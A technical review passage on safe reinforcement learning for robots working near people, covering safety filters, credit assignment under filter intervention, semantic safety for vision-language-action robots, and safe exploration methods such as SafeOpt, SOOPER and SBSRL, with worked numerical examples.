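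In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tested this on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. They started the learner in mid-air with every weight in its policy set to zero, so its first action was to let the quadrotor fall. The filter stopped the fall by applying full thrust near the floor, and the quadrotor never crashed during the test. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after about 60 it roughly followed the intended path, which dipped to 10 cm above the floor.

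In another test, Fisac and colleagues turned on a fan that the model did not include. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though the filter was running. They then added a check that compared the measured disturbances with those the model allowed. When the model looked unreliable, the safe action took over early, and the quadrotor stayed out of the fan's airflow. This check makes model errors less dangerous, but it can respond only to errors that show up in the measurements while the safe action can still prevent a crash.

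Fisac and colleagues' model used two numbers, height and vertical speed. The standard method calculates the margin at every point on a grid. With 100 values for each number, the grid has 10,000 points for two numbers and 100 million for four. A robot arm with seven joints needs 14 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have 10^28 points. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four numbers, although some larger systems can be split into smaller parts.

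### Predictive filters with a backup plan

A predictive filter plans at each step instead of calculating the whole safe set in advance. It looks for a short plan that starts as close as possible to the learner's proposed action, breaks no limits and ends in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. If it finds one, the robot takes the first action and the filter stores the rest. If it finds none, the robot follows the plan stored at the previous step.

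For example, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s is 0.9 m from a stationary person and must stay at least 0.5 m away. It can stop in 0.25 m. The learner proposes keeping this speed for another 0.1 seconds, which would take the robot 0.10 m closer. With braking, the robot needs 0.35 m and has 0.40 m available, so the filter allows the action. When the learner proposes the same action again, the robot still needs 0.35 m but has only 0.30 m. The filter finds no safe plan that starts with this action, so the robot brakes as already planned and stops 5 cm short of the limit.

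This filter lets the robot move at full speed for longer than the barrier filter with α = 1, but it leaves little margin for unexpected events. The robot takes half a second to brake, and a person walking towards it at 0.2 m/s would cover 10 cm in that time. To allow for this, the filter would have to account for the farthest the person could move while the robot brakes.

People create a deeper problem, because a place where the robot can safely stand still now may not be safe once someone walks towards it. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to keep the full guarantee among moving obstacles. Engineers often settle for a weaker guarantee, in which a collision does not count against the robot if another party made it unavoidable. That is reasonable when an adult walks into a stationary robot, but less so when the person is a toddler or a confused patient.

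| Type of filter | What the designer must supply | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Logical rules and a rough model of possible events | Needs a small number of discrete states |
| Barrier function | A suitable h, equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Finding h is hard for complex robots |
| Reachability | Unsafe states, equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Standard methods handle about four numbers |
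| Predictive filter | A model, a safe place to end each plan and limits on disturbances | Must find a plan at every step, so fast robots often need simplified linear models |

All four also need accurate enough sensors, because even a perfectly calculated filter won't protect a child the cameras have missed. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) says that reachability and barrier functions are also hard to adapt while the robot is working, because both rely on detailed knowledge of the robot and its surroundings.

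### Which action should the learner get credit for?

When a filter replaces an action, the reward comes from something the learner did not choose. Suppose the learner proposes moving at 1.0 m/s, the filter reduces this to 0.4, and the robot earns a point. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to record this:

- Credit the proposal. The learner records that 1.0 m/s earned a point.
- Penalise the proposal. The learner records the same point for 1.0 m/s, minus a penalty for triggering the filter.
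- Credit the safe action. The learner records that 0.4 m/s earned a point, and nothing about 1.0 m/s.
- Record both the penalised proposal and the safe action.

They tested these filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover near a fixed point. One filter replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one, and another with the safe action nearest to the one proposed. The table shows results after training with the PPO algorithm. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps on which the filter intervened.

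| Method | Random safe action | Nearest safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposal | −0.39, 23% | −0.31, 47% |
| Penalise the proposal | −0.28, 10% | −0.33, 44% |
| Credit the safe action | −0.43, 86% | −0.44, 68% |
| Record both | −0.36, 41% | −0.39, 57% |

Neither filter allowed any violations. Without a filter, the same algorithm scored −0.86 and had a violation rate of 94%.

Crediting the safe action was the worst method for PPO. PPO is designed to learn from actions that its current policy chose, and the filter's substitutes break that assumption. The policy also gets no direct evidence that its proposals were bad. With random substitutes, the filter overruled 86% of the policy's actions. TD3, which can learn from actions its policy did not choose, did not have this problem. With random substitutes, it triggered the filter on 7% of steps when it credited the safe action and 13%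 when it penalised the proposal.

Choosing the nearest safe action tends to leave the robot at the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are safe at the next step. With a third algorithm, SAC, the nearest-action filter intervened on about half of all steps, however Krasowski and colleagues assigned credit, compared with 5% for the random-action filter.

On average, Krasowski and colleagues got the best results from penalising the learner for proposing an unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues found an exception in a simulated maze with a moving opponent. Their learner could submit a ranked list of three actions, and the filter took the first safe one. Only the learner with this list and no penalty found the best path. If the best path runs close to danger, a penalty for triggering the filter can teach the learner to keep too far away.

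### Faster learning, over-caution and dependence

A filter can speed up learning because the robot wastes no time on plainly bad actions. If a filter ruled out 600 of the robot tutor's 655 actions in some state, the tutor would have only 55 left to try. In most of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded learners improved faster than unshielded ones. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, filtered learners started with higher rewards than unfiltered ones and learned about as fast or faster.

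Fisac and colleagues saw the opposite at the start of their first quadrotor test. The filter kept taking over near the floor, so the learner got little information about what its own commands would have done. Filters therefore seem to help most when the learner can already do something useful within the safe set, because the filter may override a learner with a very poor starting policy most of the time.

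Over-caution, by contrast, usually comes from the designer's worst-case assumptions. In the barrier example with α = 1, suppose the filter has to allow for anyone nearby walking towards the robot at the usual design speed of 1.6 m/s. The robot then cannot move towards a person unless they are more than 2.1 m away. In most school corridors, it would keep backing away from children. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a filter like this leaves the learner with only trivial safe actions, such as keeping a car stopped at the side of the road forever.

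A robot can also come to depend on its filter. If a policy gets credit for the actions the filter substitutes, training does not discourage it from proposing dangerous ones. Penalizing those proposals does not guarantee that they will stop, so Alshiekh and colleagues say that their filter, which they call a shield, must stay on after training. A policy with a spotless safety record may turn out to have been unsafe all along if a company copies it to a robot with longer arms, or if an engineer switches the filter off for a test.

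### Harms that are hard to write as distances

Engineers can sometimes express a social or psychological harm in a form that a conventional filter can use. In *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019) had a robot deliver work to a person and collect the finished work. They treated the person's backlog as a sign of stress, since too little work is boring and too much is frustrating. Their controller had to keep the backlog above 0% and no higher than 87%.

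Each delivery added 50 percentage points, so the robot had to arrive when the backlog was below about 37% but before it reached zero. Software took less than five seconds to find a controller that always did this. The guarantee depended on the person working within a known range of speeds and moving out of the robot's way by the next step when asked. It also covered only the backlog, so a level of 40% would count as a success even if the person had a headache and was miserable.

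A robot could try to detect how people feel about its behaviour instead of using a stand-in such as backlog. Zhou (2025), in *Perceived Appropriateness*, trained software to judge whether people found a robot's movements in narrow spaces appropriate. The software was right 63% of the time using only how the person and the robot moved. Adding software's estimates of people's emotions and attention raised this to 68%. With people's own reports it reached 79%, but a robot in a corridor doesn't have those reports.

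An accuracy of 68% is far too low for a filter. Suppose 50 of a robot's 1,000 actions are inappropriate, and the software is equally accurate for appropriate and inappropriate ones. It would miss 16 inappropriate actions and block 304 appropriate ones. It would also be too late to prevent an action, because people react only once the robot has started it. Such software could still detect when the robot should do something else. Zhou found that people in narrow spaces mostly wanted a robot that had behaved badly to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong, so one response might work for many mistakes.

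### Filters that learn from images

Some physical harms are also hard to describe in equations. Nobody can easily write a formula for spilling the contents of an open bag, although anyone can recognise a spill in a picture. In 2025 Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy introduced latent safety filters for such cases. Their method has three parts:

1. A neural network learns a world model from recordings of the robot at work. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how the list will change after each action.
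2. A classifier learns from labelled examples which latent states are failures, such as a spill.
3. The system runs an approximate version of reachability on the latent states, to learn which actions would make a failure unavoidable and which would prevent it.

The filter was used to stop a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents or toppling objects in a cluttered space. It worked both with learned policies and with a person steering the arm. Ordinary reachability analysis is limited by the need to store a safety margin for every point on a grid. The filter avoids the grid by using a neural network to estimate the margin.

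The filter needs training examples of failures, or something like them. Shinde and colleagues note that such filters require either a high-quality simulator or several recordings of the robot interacting with the object. Examples of spilled sweets are easy to collect, but a robot tutor would need examples of children becoming distressed, which nobody should produce on purpose and no simulator reproduces well.

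### Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models make it harder to list the dangers in advance, because some can perform tasks they were not trained on. A designer who doesn't know what the robot will be asked to do cannot write a rule for every object it might pick up.

A conventional filter can still check such a robot's movements, because it needs only the proposed command, not the reasoning behind it. AEGIS, a safety layer published in December 2025, uses barrier functions to keep a model-driven arm from hitting obstacles. But a filter based on distance would let the arm put a metal bowl in a microwave, as long as it didn't hit anything.

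Such checks need some understanding of what objects are for, which researchers call semantic safety. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark for it in 2025. They generated undesirable situations from images of real scenes and from hospital injury reports, then tested whether AI models judged them as people did. They also had models write and revise "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules for a robot to follow. With the best constitution, a model agreed with people 84.3% of the time.

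That left it disagreeing in about one case out of six. Newer models probably do better, but a written rule that a model usually applies correctly is still not a hard limit. A semantic check can also be too slow for individual movements, so it makes more sense to use it to judge the task before the robot starts and to use a barrier function or predictive filter to check each movement.

### What a learned filter cannot guarantee

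A conventional filter guarantees safety only if it never accepts an unsafe action and another safe action always exists afterwards. Learning can undermine both conditions. A classifier may mistake a failure for a safe state, and a learned world model may omit a possible outcome. An estimated safety margin may be positive even when the robot can no longer avoid failure. At best, the guarantee becomes a probability of safety that applies only to situations like those in the training or test data.

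Even that probability can mislead while a robot is exploring. Suppose tests show that a learned filter misses 1% of unsafe actions. If the robot proposes 200 unsafe actions an hour, two should get through. But reinforcement learning favors actions that earn high rewards, and a dangerous shortcut that the filter wrongly accepts may be one of them. The robot would then repeat it, so the share of unsafe actions that get through could rise far above 1%. Exploration also leads the robot into unusual states, where the filter has the least training data.

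Designers can reduce this danger by retesting the filter on the actions the current policy proposes and by keeping simpler, conventional limits in place. The learned filter can then add protection against spills or misused objects, while the conventional limits still prevent the arm from hitting someone hard.

### Appropriateness, adaptivity and autonomy with a safety filter

A filter with an accurate model protects the partner from the robot's first action onward, even if the policy is poor. Of the mechanisms considered so far, only this one can rule out specified harms during exploration without also restricting plainly safe actions. But most of the evidence comes from simple machines. Of the 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning that Krasowski and colleagues found, only three dealt with robots that handle objects. Filters can enforce a few explicit rules against social harms,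 but the robot still needs a supervisor or a good policy to avoid other social harms.

Blocking unsafe actions restricts adaptivity less than a fixed speed limit does, because the learner can try anything inside the safe set. How much it can learn depends on the size of that set, and a cautious designer may exclude behaviour that would suit a particular partner. For example, a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m away cannot help a patient who wants it to come close enough to hold a cup.

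A filter raises autonomy because no person has to watch for the hazards it covers. Autonomy is usually measured as the share of time a robot runs without human help, so the quadrotor policy that the filter overruled 86% of the time would get a perfect score. An engineer should therefore record the filter's interventions separately from the supervisor's. A policy that the filter rarely overrules has probably learned to act safely within the limits the filter checks, but one that it overrules constantly may have learned very little, even if the robot needs no human help.

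## Can a robot start from safe behaviour and widen it gradually?

A safety filter enforces limits that somebody has set in advance, such as a minimum distance. Some limits are hard to set because they depend on the person. For example, there is no standard figure for how fast a robot can hand a cup to a particular patient without alarming them. But a very slow handover is almost certainly fine, and a slightly faster one will probably feel much the same. The robot can therefore start with a few actions that its designers know to be safe and add others only when the evidence rules out harm.

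### How SafeOpt works

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. Each action x has an unknown score f(x), and the robot must never try an action that scores below a limit h. The designer supplies at least one safe action and a number L, the most the score can change per unit of difference between two actions.

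SafeOpt predicts scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is small near actions the robot has tried and grows with distance from them. Each action gets a lower and an upper confidence bound:

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − √β σ(x)

u(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x)

Here μ(x) is the predicted score, σ(x) is its standard deviation, and β sets how cautious the bounds are. Each round has five steps:

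1. The algorithm updates both bounds with the latest result. It keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps the old one, so the bounds can tighten but never loosen.
2. It adds an action x′ to the safe set if some action x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two actions.
3. It lists the safe actions that might be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as every other safe action's lower bound.
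4. It lists the safe actions that might enlarge the set. An action qualifies if a result as good as its upper bound would let a new action pass the test in step 2.
5. The robot tries the most uncertain action on either list.

The robot uses the lower bound to determine which actions it may take and the upper bound to judge which are worth trying. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler algorithm that always tried the safe action with the highest upper bound. It sometimes got stuck because it did not try low-scoring actions at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

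SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it tries is safe. The proof also shows that after a finite number of tries it finds an action almost as good as the best one it could safely reach. The tests with real data used existing records of film ratings and of muscle responses in rats with spinal injuries, so the algorithm's choices could not hurt anyone.

SafeOpt uses one score for both safety and performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends it so that a robot can maximise one quantity while keeping others within limits. In one experiment, a quadrotor tried 30 settings of its flight controller. None fell below the safety limit, although the range it could choose from included settings certain to cause a crash.

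### Raising a handover speed

Suppose a robot hands objects to a patient, who rates each handover for comfort from 0 to 10. The robot should work as fast as it can while average comfort stays at 5 or above. The designers know that 0.2 m/s is safe, and they assume that comfort changes by at most 2 points for every 0.1 m/s change in speed. Individual ratings at the same speed vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, so after n handovers at one speed, the margin of error for average comfort is 2/√n points.

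| Speed tested | Handovers at this speed | Comfort, lower to upper bound | Pessimistic estimate for the next speed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 4 | 7.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 | Tries 0.3 m/s |
| 0.3 m/s | 6 | 7.7 to 9.3 | 5.7 | Tries 0.4 m/s |
| 0.4 m/s | 6 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 5.2 | Tries 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s | 11 | 6.2 to 7.4 | 4.2 | Repeats 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s | 100 | 6.5 to 6.9 | 4.5 | Stops widening |

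Each pessimistic estimate is the lower bound minus 2 points. After 11 handovers at 0.5 m/s, the robot isn't allowed to try 0.6 m/s, but more ratings could change that. If the true comfort were 7.4, the estimate for 0.6 m/s would be 5.4, which would be acceptable. After 100 handovers, the upper bound has fallen to 6.9. Even in the best case, the estimate for 0.6 m/s would then be 4.9, so more ratings can't make that speed acceptable.

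The patient might rate 0.6 m/s at 5.5, but the robot will never find out, because it can't rule out a rating below 5. It has also used 116 handovers, most of them to learn that it had to stop.

### What the guarantee depends on

Somebody has to know a safe behaviour to start from. This is easy for a handover, since the robot can move very slowly, but harder for a robot tutor, because saying nothing may leave a child stuck.

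The effects of an action must also change smoothly as the action changes. If comfort fell by 4 points between 0.4 and 0.5 m/s, for instance because the motor began to whine, the robot in the example would have tried 0.5 m/s and upset the patient. Such a drop is plausible. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), a study of an industrial arm that adapted to the person beside it, three participants said the non-adaptive version sounded louder and more frightening.

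Comfort can also depend on things the robot isn't varying. In *CALM* (2026), 41 people judged a robot arm as it approached them in four postures and two spaces. Posture had a large effect on comfort and the space a smaller one, and 36 of the 41 felt more constrained in one of the spaces. A speed that passed the test with the arm held vertically might therefore fail with the arm stretched out straight, the posture people liked least.

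The third requirement is a reliable estimate of uncertainty, and software for SafeOpt has often failed to meet it. The original proof sets the width of the bounds using β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where B limits how complicated the score function can be, γ measures how much the data could reveal about it, and t counts the tries. With δ = 5% and γ = 1, the bounds are about 90 standard deviations from the prediction on the first try. A robot with bounds that wide would never leave its starting point, so programmers usually replace the formula with a constant such as 2 standard deviations, as in the handover example.

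*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured the effect of this shortcut. In 10,000 simulated runs with the constant set to 2, SafeOpt tried something unsafe in 2,862. A newer, much tighter formula gave no unsafe runs with the correct value of B. With a quarter of that value, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the theoretical limit was about 100. If B is too large, the robot may stop exploring altogether.

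Engineers have no reliable way to work out B from what they know about a machine, according to Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. They propose an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety depends only on L and on a known limit E to the error in any one measurement. It accepts a new action x′ if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where y is the score just measured for action x. If both limits are right, LoSBO never tries an unsafe action. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) takes another route and estimates B from the data, with a safety proof for the resulting algorithm. For a physical system, L may follow from the laws of motion. For a patient's comfort it would have to come from earlier studies of people, and individuals may be more sensitive than those studies suggest.

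### From single settings to whole policies

SafeOpt assumes that one try does not affect the next, but a robot that moves around has to consider where each action leaves it. Shinde and colleagues therefore add a state to the safe set only if it meets three conditions. The state must be safe, the robot must have a guaranteed way back from it to the starting set, and the robot must be able to reach it through states that also meet those two conditions. They require this even when the results of actions are partly random, as when a wheel slips. A way back is hard to guarantee around people, because a child the robot startled may still be frightened after the robot returns to its corner.

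Two methods published in 2026 widen a whole policy instead of a few settings. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues released in January, uses its cautious backup policy as the starting point for a more ambitious one. The robot may take an action from the new policy only if

cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

Here d is the limit on expected cost, and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of that cost if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the robot's learned model of the world is uncertain.

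Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has already used 4, and discounting is negligible. Its model predicts a further cost of 3, and uncertainty adds 5. The total of 12 is too high, so the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the amount added for uncertainty might fall to 2, which brings the total to 9. The robot may then take the action it previously had to avoid.

The new policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes harm nobody. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have received. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover only where it can do better by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, because data from them let it widen its behaviour.

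Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that there are known limits on how sharply the robot's motion, rewards and costs can change and on how complicated its motion is. The cautious policy must also be safe under every model the prior knowledge allows. Under these conditions, they also prove that the total reward lost through learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

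Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published a different method in May, called SBSRL:

1. It draws many sample models of how the robot might behave and trims any part of them that conflicts with the data so far.
2. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost stays below the limit, with a margin, in every one of the sample models.
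3. The policy must also pass through situations uncertain enough to teach the robot something.
4. The robot runs the policy for one episode and updates its model. When no safe policy would teach it enough, it stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy.

The theorem again assumes that disturbances follow a bell curve. The designer must also know how far the robot's real behaviour can differ from the initial model, and at least one policy must be safe by a margin throughout that range. If these conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode keeps expected cost within the limit.

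The proof also needs at least one sample model to be close to the truth, which can take an enormous number of samples. The required number is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of quantities that describe the robot's state, B limits the error of the initial model, and φ grows as the required match gets closer. With δ = 1%, B = 2 and φ = 3, one quantity requires 682 samples and four require more than two billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

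| Method | Test | Cost during learning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Five simulated tasks, starting from policies trained with the wrong physics | Within the limit on all five | Matched or beat every rival that stayed within the limit |
| SOOPER | Simulated navigation, starting from 2 million recorded steps | Within the limit | Beat all three rivals |
| SOOPER | Real remote-controlled car, five runs | Within the limit | About twice the reward of the cautious policy |
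| SBSRL | Two simulated tasks of swinging a pendulum upright, five runs each | Within the limit in every episode | Near-optimal reward; a version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both |
| SBSRL | Real remote-controlled car, three runs | Within the limit | Better than the starting policy; checking only the average led to higher costs |

The experiments compared SOOPER with methods including SAILR, which also relies on a backup policy, and two standard algorithms that do not guarantee safety during learning. On the real cars, both methods used groups of neural networks and treated disagreement among the networks as a measure of uncertainty. This worked in the tests, but the theorems hold only if the true values fall within the estimated uncertainty ranges.

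Neither team describes a person near the robot in any of these tests. In SBSRL's car experiment, the cost was the energy the car lost in collisions with tyres, so the car could hit tyres and still stay within a limit above zero. Both methods assume the robot can return to a starting position after each episode.

### Preparing in a simulator

A robot can do much of its learning before it is used around people. SOOPER's cautious policy for the real car came from a simulator. The theory holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as its maximum error is known.

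The same reasoning would apply to a simulator of people. Suppose a simulated patient predicts comfort ratings to within 1.5 points, and the lowest acceptable rating is 5. The robot can then safely start at any speed with a predicted rating of 6.5 or more. If the error can reach 3 points, the robot must start at speeds with a predicted rating of 8 or more. A less accurate simulator still helps, but it leaves the robot with more to learn from the real patient.

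Senft argued in 2018 that no simulator of people was accurate enough to train social behaviour. Language models have since made it much easier to simulate someone who talks. But a robot tutor also has to respond when a child hesitates, looks away or gets bored, and a model can produce convincing conversation without simulating these behaviours accurately. To use a simulated child as a safe starting point, designers would have to compare its reactions with those of many real children. They would need to measure the largest errors, not just the average, because the robot could do its worst harm where the simulation is least accurate.

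A simulated partner also has to respond to the same things a real partner would. If it reacted only to the robot's speed and distance, it would miss the effect of arm posture that *CALM* found. A policy trained with that partner could learn to approach with the arm outstretched because nothing in the simulation discouraged it.

### Starting from demonstrations

A robot can also start from recorded behaviour. SOOPER learned one of its cautious policies entirely from recorded data, but needed 2 million steps of it. The robot tutor in the SPARC study took about 1,250 actions in three hours, so recording 2 million would take about 4,800 hours. The comparison is rough because a simulated step is much shorter than a remark or a hint, but social robots have far less data to start from. Even a robot that copies a safe teacher may behave unsafely, because copying errors can compound.

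AutoSERL uses a single demonstration and keeps the robot close to it with simple geometry. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to replace the person who watches and corrects the robot in Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL. It has three rules:

- A window slides along the demonstrated path as the robot works. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, the arm moves back to within 5 mm of it.
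- If the robot makes less than 5 mm of progress in 20 steps while it is near the object, it returns to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten corrections, the corrections stop for good.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the robots succeeded in all 50 attempts at every task with the corrections switched off. HIL-SERL took 6 to 70 minutes to reach the same level and was faster on only one task. SERL, an earlier method without corrections, started with 20 demonstrations and trained for as long as AutoSERL, but failed every attempt at four of the tasks.

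The robot improved on the demonstration it learned from, inserting a plug in 54 steps where the clumsy demonstration took 99. The rules also depended on one another. With the sliding window but no recovery rule, the robot did worse than with SERL, because the window sometimes steered it into positions where it got stuck.

AutoSERL doesn't estimate the risk of an action, and it has no safety proof. The robot avoids obstacles because the person who gave the demonstration avoided them. If someone reached across the path, none of the three rules would stop the arm, and the sliding window could pull it towards their hand. The last rule removes the corrections once the robot has succeeded at the task, but success isn't evidence that its new movements are safe. Around people, a robot trained this way would still need limits on force and speed. A robot tutor would also need a different measure of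 closeness, because physical distance can't show how close a remark is to a good one.

### How widening can fail

Safe behaviour may come in separate regions. Suppose a patient is comfortable when a robot hands over a cup from directly in front or from the right, but dislikes any angle in between because the arm blocks the view of the door. A robot that starts in front and widens its approach a few degrees at a time through safe angles will never reach the right-hand side, even if handing over the cup from there would be much better. Vignola and colleagues' theorem has this limit because it guarantees a near-optimal policy only among those connected to the starting point through safe policies.

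*GoSafe* (2021) crosses such gaps by letting the robot try a distant policy and switching to a backup if something starts to go wrong. This works when the backup can act before any limit is broken, as when an arm stops before it hits a wall. It doesn't work when the robot can detect a harm only after it has happened, such as a patient feeling trapped.

People's reactions also change, but SafeOpt assumes that each action's score is fixed, so its safe set never shrinks. Berkenkamp and colleagues' practical version recalculates the set from all the data, but old results can outweigh new ones. Suppose the patient in the handover example develops a sore shoulder and starts rating 0.5 m/s at 4 instead of 6.7. If the robot weights all ratings equally, the pessimistic estimate falls below 5 only after about 140 of these uncomfortable handovers. A designer can make the robot forget old ratings, but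 it then has to keep collecting new ones to show that its current actions are still safe.

Differences between people are easier to handle. Berkenkamp and colleagues let the score depend on a context, such as the patient's identity, so that the robot can use what it learned from similar contexts. If it knows no safe action for a new context, it can stop and ask an expert. The designer decides in advance how to measure similarity, and a mistake could lead the robot to treat a frail patient like a sturdy one. People differ even on simple tasks. In *Text2Interaction* (2024), 18 people received a screwdriver from a robot, and half chose an intermediate controller setting while half chose an expert one.

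Widening is also slow, and gets slower as the number of settings grows. SafeOpt checks every combination of settings on a grid. If each setting has ten possible values, speed alone gives 10 options, but speed, height, angle, distance and grip force together give 100,000. Fiedler and colleagues' version avoids the grid, but each trial with a person still takes just as long.

### Appropriateness, adaptivity and autonomy with gradual widening

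Gradual widening can keep behaviour appropriate from the first action if the starting behaviour is safe and the robot can measure the relevant harm. It works well for quantities such as speed, distance and pressure, but poorly for conversation, because changing one word can reverse a remark's effect, so no useful value of L exists. SOOPER and SBSRL limit only the average harm across episodes, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

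The approach looks most promising for personalisation, since the robot can find a different limit for each partner. *PrioriTouch* (2025) shows that people value personalisation, although it does not test the algorithms above. Eight people without visible mobility limitations took part in simulated bed baths and told the robot when its touch was uncomfortable. Seven preferred the method that adapted to their preferences. The participants had to feel some discomfort before they could report it, which a robot that widened its behaviour cautiously would try to avoid. That caution also limits what a robot can learn, because it will not find a good action that it can reach only by trying a bad one first.

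The robot is highly autonomous by the usual measure, because no supervisor has to approve each action. But it does need feedback on how its partner feels. In the handover example, the patient gave 116 ratings to settle one speed. Asking for that many ratings shifts work from the supervisor to the person the robot is supposed to help.
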